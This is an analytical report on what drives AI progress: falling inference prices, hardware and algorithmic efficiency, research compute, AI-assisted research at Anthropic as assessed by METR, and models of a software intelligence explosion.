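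*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that GPT-4-level capability cost about $60 per million output tokens in early 2023 and less than $1.50 two years later. It attributes the fall to newer Nvidia chips, a price war among providers, and more efficient architectures such as mixture-of-experts.

### Measuring the decline

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in November 2025). They collected old versions of Artificial Analysis's price pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest price for each model. They then multiplied this price by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI ran it on a benchmark, so a model with cheap tokens counts as expensive if it reasons at great length.

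For each benchmark, they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time and logit(score) = ln(score/(1 − score)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price.

The price of a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. To get from this to algorithmic progress, the team first looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to its running cost. The team then divided the decline by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a factor of about 3. The table gives yearly factors, with 90% confidence intervals:

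| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, is based on only 13 price observations, and its interval includes price increases.

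To see what these factors mean, suppose a certain score costs $100 at the start of a year. Dividing the trend for all models by the trend for open models gives a rough factor for competition:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond: factor | Cost afterwards | Mock AIME: factor | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | $87 | 2.49 | $40 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | $61 | 1.43 | $28 |
| Algorithms | 3.22 | $19 | 3.28 | $8.60 |

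On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the price decline on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mathematics test, while competition accounts for 9% and 37%. Profit margins probably didn't shrink by such different amounts for the two kinds of question, so the competition factor must also reflect other differences between open and closed models, or chance.

### Doubts about the factor of 3

The hardware correction is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the title of their source refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.30. Using 1.30 would leave a factor of 3.5 for algorithms on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rise in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which would leave 3.1.

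These differences are small, but measures of raw speed may miss much of what chips contribute to inference. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses speed at 32-bit precision, which misses gains from lower precision. Memory and the connections between chips matter too. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If inference performance per dollar had outpaced raw performance per dollar by the same ratio in 2024 and 2025, the hardware factor would be about 2.6 and the factor for algorithms only 1.7.

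Prices of open models can also differ from costs. *AI Token Futures Market* describes providers with spare capacity selling below marginal cost to win customers. A constant subsidy would not affect the trend, but a growing one would make prices fall faster than costs. If providers went from charging 20% above cost to 20% below it within a year, prices would fall by a factor of 1.5 without any technical progress, and correcting for this would reduce the 3.2 to 2.1.

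The factor of 3 also describes only the models that offered the best value when they came out. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of 1.2 a year, less than the hardware improvement alone. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also optimise for other things, such as speed. But choosing the best-value models for one benchmark also favours small models that developers have tuned to that kind of question, and a buyer who uses such a model for other work doesn't get the same capability for less money.

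Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a fall in the number of operations a task requires. Their remainder also includes other savings, such as better batching, which lowers the cost of a token without reducing the number of operations. They compare their result with the 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that gain accumulated over two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

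Tadepalli notes that the factor of 3.2 is close to estimates of gains in training efficiency. This offers limited reassurance, because the two rates needn't match. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. If training becomes three times as efficient, the model needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of about 1.7, and its running cost per token falls by the same factor. A threefold fall in running costs would therefore require a further factor of 1.7 from longer training of small models, distillation, better serving software or fewer tokens.

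### The price of the best result

While reaching a given level of performance became cheaper, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting cost about $3,000 per task on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

The price of a given level of capability can fall while the price of the best available result rises. Suppose the best score this year is 60% and costs $100. Next year, the same score costs $15, and a new model scores 80% for $500. A company that needs only 60% then pays 85% less, while one that always buys the best result pays five times as much.

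Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores improved at a fixed price. Progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast as without a price limit, but progress was only 15% slower on the mathematics test and 19% slower on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped most on mathematics and programming without directly raising inference costs. However, Ord attributed 92% of one Claude model's gain on the same mathematics test to longer reasoning. Both can be true if falling token prices let newer models reason for longer within the same budget.

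### Price data from 2026

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

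The cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. It fell by a factor of 75 a year when a level was new, but by only 4.7 a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking markup, and an average over many new levels overstates technical progress.

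*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, similar to the ECI, and estimated that the price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. The price of a typical existing model fell by only 7% a year, so nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price.

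| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at fixed scores | 2023–2025 | 9–900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | 2024–2025 | 5–12 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at fixed scores | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7 |

Following the whole market doesn't fully explain Zhu's low result, because the price per token of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 also fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. One likely reason for the gap is that newer models need fewer tokens for the same score, which a price per token doesn't reflect. Zhu tried to calculate a price per completed task, but he had token counts from only one point in time and couldn't tell whether that price rose or fell. His task data also included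 only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so he can't use it to test the factor of 13.

Zhu's index is also sensitive to its capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed patterns consistent with contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing these six barely changed the ranking of models but, with one standard correction for measurement error, reduced the measured yearly price decline from 53% to 30%. This is because contamination mainly changes how far apart models are on the scale rather than their order, and those distances determine how much extra capability a new model appears to offer.

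The index stopped falling between January and July 2026. Slower efficiency gains or higher markups could explain this. *AI Token Futures Market* described a glut in March, whereas Epoch AI wrote in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If shortages replaced the glut, prices could have stayed flat while running costs kept falling.

### What cheaper inference makes possible

Cheaper inference lets users buy more attempts and longer reasoning. In the earlier example, each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success. If the price falls fivefold, the budget for ten attempts covers 50, and the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 64% with the same model.

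Developers also benefit during reinforcement learning. If generating attempts takes 80% of the compute and the cost of generating them falls by two-thirds, a training step costs 47% of what it did, so the same budget pays for about twice as many steps. Synthetic training text also becomes cheaper to produce.

When prices fall because of a smaller markup, customers can buy more tokens, but a developer running its own model gains nothing. Only better algorithms and hardware let it generate more training data for the same cost.

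### Developers with less compute

Efficiency gains that spread through the industry also help developers who can't afford the largest training runs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends a constant amount on training compute with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips, algorithms and data, so the developer with constant spending also gains effective compute, but more slowly.

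Whether the smaller developer catches up depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has an upper limit, as a benchmark score does, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the limit. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. Log(log C) grows extremely slowly, since squaring C adds only a constant to it. Most unlimited measures in use, such as METR's time horizon, grow faster.

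The same two developers can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose both start with a time horizon of one hour, and the smaller developer's horizon doubles each year while the larger one's quadruples. The curve METR uses, with a slope of 1, gives their success on one-hour tasks:

| Year | Smaller developer's horizon | Larger developer's horizon | Smaller developer's success | Larger developer's success |
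|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 1,024 hours | 97% | 99.9% |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 14 percentage points and then shrinks to 3, while the gap between the horizons grows to almost 1,000 hours. Customers who only need help with one-hour tasks would soon have little reason to pay for the larger developer's model, but those who want to delegate months of work would still have a strong reason to do so.

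Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The Arena leaderboard rates models by having people compare their answers. The top rating there was about 1,500, so a 3.3% lead would be about 48 points. With a 48-point lead, the usual rating formula implies that people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time.

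Fogelson and colleagues assume that efficiency gains reach everyone. Leading developers keep many methods secret, which slows the others down, but if some progress spreads, the gap still closes in the long run on measures with an upper limit. Likewise, a user with a fixed inference budget can eventually come close to a richer user's benchmark score, though this may take many years.

As long as a rival's hardware and algorithms keep improving, government limits on its chips only delay it from reaching a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But limits could preserve a lasting advantage where more capability always helps, for example in the number of targets an attacker can handle at once.

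## Research compute and AI systems that do AI research

Better recipes, data and training environments come from research, which needs people with ideas and compute to run the experiments that test them. AI systems now do some of the researchers' work. If this makes research faster, the other drivers will improve faster too, but even the companies doing the research find the effect hard to measure.

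### People, experiments and compute

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large one runs on many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and step in.

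Experiments use a lot of compute because small ones can mislead, as the tests of sparse attention showed. If a company plans a final training run of 10^26 FLOPs, testing an idea with 1% of that compute takes 10^24 FLOPs, so a hundred such tests use as much compute as the final run.

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for how people and compute combine, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

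research progress per year ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here labor includes how fast people work. Doubling labor alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers any value from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labor.

### How companies divide their compute

Experiments compete with final training runs and customer use for chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

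The speed of a company's research depends on how it divides its compute as well as how much it has. If a company raises the share it uses for experiments from 20% to 30% by using less to serve customers, it has 1.5 times as much research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, its research then goes 1.2 times as fast without any new chips.

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures for one week in July. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's AI research compute, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of the company's total compute went to experiments, final training runs or customers.

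The 12% also doesn't measure the share of research that AI performs, because an agent may use very little compute to write the code for an experiment that then occupies thousands of chips. Figures from a single week can't show a trend, but regular reports could. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

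### How much AI helps researchers

The most widely quoted measure is AI's share of new code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google.

These shares are a poor measure of speed, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

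Code volume has the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company presumably didn't think they were worth that much of an engineer's time.

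In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was 4 times as much. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The March survey had a larger sample, but that doesn't address METR's further objection that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

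"Four times as productive" can also have several meanings. Greenblatt distinguishes between making all employees work faster, which he calls serial acceleration, and adding more employees. Making employees faster helps much more, because extra people don't shorten a chain of steps that depend on each other. Employees might instead be estimating how long last week's work would have taken without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI made them easy. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated the serial acceleration from Mythos Preview at about 1.55 times.

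A controlled trial doesn't rely on self-assessment. Researchers randomly decide which tasks engineers may do with AI and compare how long the tasks take. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, METR's trial found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. However, trials take a lot of effort, and the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. Trials also measure single tasks, not a company's progress.

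METR has also tried a cheaper method, estimating time savings from 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with Claude Code. METR's *Notes* describe this as a way to find an upper limit on the gain. People tend to give an agent the tasks it does well, so they probably save more time on those tasks than on the rest of their work.

Tests of the models themselves show which parts of research they can do. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

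This task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and much research has neither. Even in ordinary programming, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

Anthropic tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments, deliberately picked because its researchers had chosen badly. Without seeing what happened next, a model suggested the next step, and another model judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. The rise suggests that the models' judgment is improving, but because of how the moments were picked, the results don't show that the models choose better than researchers in general.

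### From faster tasks to faster progress

A large speedup on some tasks produces a smaller one overall, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the total:

overall speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up and s is the factor by which it does so. If 60% of the work goes 8 times faster, that part shrinks from 60% of the original time to 7.5%. The other 40% is unchanged, so the whole takes 47.5% of the original time and goes about 2.1 times faster.

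| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share goes 8 times faster | Overall speedup if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

The law is a useful check on survey answers. If tools make the tasks they help with 8 times faster, they must help with 86% of a person's work to make that person 4 times faster overall.

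In practice, people do more of a task when it becomes quicker, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they try far more ideas.

This can make the gain larger than under Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A common assumption is that people spend a fixed share of their time on coding, however fast it gets. If the share is a third, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2, whereas Amdahl's law gives 1.4. But if half of the new code is worthless, coding is only 4 times as productive and the gain falls to a factor of 1.6.

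Even a large gain for researchers is diluted again at the level of the company, because research also needs compute. In Greenblatt's formula, staff who work 4 times as fast with the same compute speed up research by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress goes

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

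The result would be 1.3 with a labor exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 with an exponent of 0.7. His own estimate of 1.55 for staff speed gives only about 1.2.

By this formula, staff would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which Greenblatt interprets as an uplift of about 40 times. He suspects the two figures measure different things, since people who report a 40-fold uplift in a survey might not work 40 times as fast.

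### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to look for a change in the pace of capability gains and then ask what caused it. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

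The data included scores for unreleased models and the dates employees got access to them, so METR could follow progress that outsiders couldn't see. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

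| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among tasks. These assumptions change the spacing between models, which changes how much steeper the recent trend looks. Most of them fit the data about equally well, so the range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval.

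METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It says this estimate is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

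If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. In Greenblatt's formula, with research compute unchanged, staff would have to work about 4 times as fast to produce that increase. That speedup matches the median in the March survey and is far above his own estimate of 1.55, although Anthropic's staff had better models by October. Taken literally, the Slack figure of 12 would make progress almost 3 times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR considers plausible.

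AI mostly helped people do research rather than doing it alone. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR understood AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but that researchers described signs that this could happen soon. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

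Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In its public report in August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

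Anthropic's redactions make all of this hard to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the difficulty and agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

The redactions weaken the 80% figure more than the twofold one. Outsiders can at least compare the twofold figure with public benchmark scores, but the 80% figure is a subjective judgment about causes, which they cannot reconstruct when most of the best evidence is missing.

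### Other explanations for the acceleration

Larger training runs were a popular explanation for faster AI progress in spring 2026, after Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of AECI progress in two months. Todd noted that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculated that Anthropic had trained it with about 10^27 FLOPs. If so, progress might have slowed again once Anthropic could no longer increase training compute by as much.

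METR later confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute after seeing internal data. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOPs also supports this conclusion, although Mythos Preview may be one of the exceptions.

Anthropic may also have concentrated on the kinds of tasks that raise benchmark scores. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks than the ECI, and METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier, hard-to-grade work. An outside estimate put Mythos Preview on the existing ECI trend, but it isn't independent evidence for this explanation because, as a reader of Todd's article pointed out, it was converted from Anthropic's AECI figures.

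The acceleration isn't only an artefact of AECI, because nostalgebraist also finds it in the ordinary ECI. But both indices consist of benchmarks, so neither can show whether open-ended work has sped up as much. AECI can also understate progress. One internal model in Anthropic's August risk report scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the company's description that the model was several releases ahead for internal use.

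The explanation that Anthropic was catching up with competitors is harder to dismiss. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from reinforcement learning, which had given OpenAI the same gain in 2024. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration, the industry's frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by a similar factor. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the acceleration that year.

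OpenAI's researchers also have coding agents, so if agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect some acceleration at OpenAI too. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, but METR found no matching acceleration in capability indices.

However, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in early 2025, so late adoption of reinforcement learning would have to mean late adoption at large scale. Based on the newest unreleased models, METR also thought a lasting change was more likely than a one-time jump. This is evidence against a brief catch-up, but not against nostalgebraist's version, in which the faster pace continues after the new methods arrive.

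Research compute and hiring may explain much of the rest. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI made researchers faster, but argues that this would have given Anthropic good reason to increase their compute. If staff can test twice as many ideas, twice as much compute for experiments becomes worthwhile.

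If both inputs rise by a factor K, research in Greenblatt's formula goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct help and 36% to the additional compute. The acceleration also becomes easier to explain, because staff need to work only about 2.2 times as fast, instead of 4 times, for overall progress to go 1.8 times as fast.

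METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli observes that it did not rule out research compute. Anthropic's total spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but this doesn't show whether research compute was the cause, because steady growth in compute also supported the slower progress before October 2025. Research compute could explain an acceleration only if it started to grow faster, either because total compute did or because Anthropic shifted more of its compute to experiments.

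The split also depends on the cost of additional compute. Extra chips for experiments are either bought or taken from training runs or customers, and each may cost the company more than the last. If so, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI's direct help would explain more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if this marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.

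METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the additional compute, and a figure of 80% could be right. But a government that wants to slow the acceleration needs to know what would happen if Anthropic kept the AI tools without the additional compute. On Tadepalli's figures, a limit on research compute would remove more than a third of the acceleration.

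## How the drivers multiply, limit and feed one another

To a first approximation, the drivers multiply. If a developer's training compute grows 4-fold in a year and its software becomes 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold. If the same happens the next year, effective compute grows 144-fold over the two years, with a factor of 16 from compute and 9 from software.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 6.5 points on the ECI for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, a 12-fold increase in effective compute would add about 16 points. The estimate is probably too high, because the newer models in the data had better software as well as more compute.

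### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying two gains gives their combined gain only if each is the same size with or without the other. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer data and newer recipes together gave about a third of the product of their separate gains.

Forecasters can easily count the gain from reasoning models twice. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores, including some from reasoning models, to estimate a sixfold yearly gain. Epoch AI separately estimated that the first reasoning models were worth about 10 times as much training compute. Multiplying the two estimates gives 60, but the sixfold gain already includes part of the tenfold gain. Another part of the tenfold gain comes from longer answers rather than more efficient training.

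Some improvements also do little until compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who adopted it while scaling compute 100,000-fold, from 10^20 to 10^25, would get the fourfold gain. Without the extra compute, the developer's training would become only 10% more efficient.

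Total past progress is the same however one divides the credit among the drivers, but the division matters when a forecaster asks what would happen if one driver stopped, and especially whether software could keep improving quickly without more chips.

### When software improves the research that improves software

Economists have a standard model of research, which forecasters have adapted to AI:

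growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort makes progress 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, progress slows by a factor of 1.41 each time efficiency doubles, unless research effort increases.

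While people do the research, research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy chips. If AI did all of it, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R would then rise in proportion to software efficiency S, so the growth rate of S would be proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow if it were below 1.

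Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.75, β = 0.5) | r = 0.75 (λ = 0.75, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months |
| Ninth | 1.5 months | 24 months |

Software becomes 512 times as efficient after nine doublings, which take two and a half years in the first case and ten years in the second.

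The first case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 38 months, because each doubling takes less time than the last and the times add up to a finite total. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round includes a training run of some minimum length, progress can still become very fast, but not infinitely fast.

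### Estimates of r

If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, its history is enough to calculate r. A steady rate means that growing research effort has just offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = (growth rate of software efficiency)/(growth rate of research effort)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives an r of ln 3/ln 3, or 1. Anson Ho of Epoch AI believes efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which would give an r of ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1.

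Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a range of 1 to 4 based on several kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a central value of 1.2. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r separately for language models and computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had earlier studied computer chess. Tadepalli compares these results with his own estimate, which mainly uses the falling price of inference:

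| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly inference prices | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

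Most central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than analysts assume, the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill think the data are too unreliable to settle the debate without experiments.

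Davidson and Houlden nevertheless estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, once AI can fully automate the research.

### When AI does only part of the research

The loop could also become self-sustaining before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this:

r × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per e-fold gain in efficiency) > 1

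They assume that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in training compute, so the last term is 6.5. With r equal to 1, each ECI point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and research effort has to double over that span for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

They estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers little measurable help in early 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported being 4 times as productive with AI, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under 50%, so progress would slow if staff and chip numbers stayed fixed.

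This calculation is very rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and probably overstates the gain. It also covers only staff, while research effort includes compute. By Greenblatt's formula, staff who work 4 times as fast raise research effort only about 2.15-fold, or 5% per point. A slope lower than 6.5 would raise the threshold. With a slope of 4, each point would have to add 25%.

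However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

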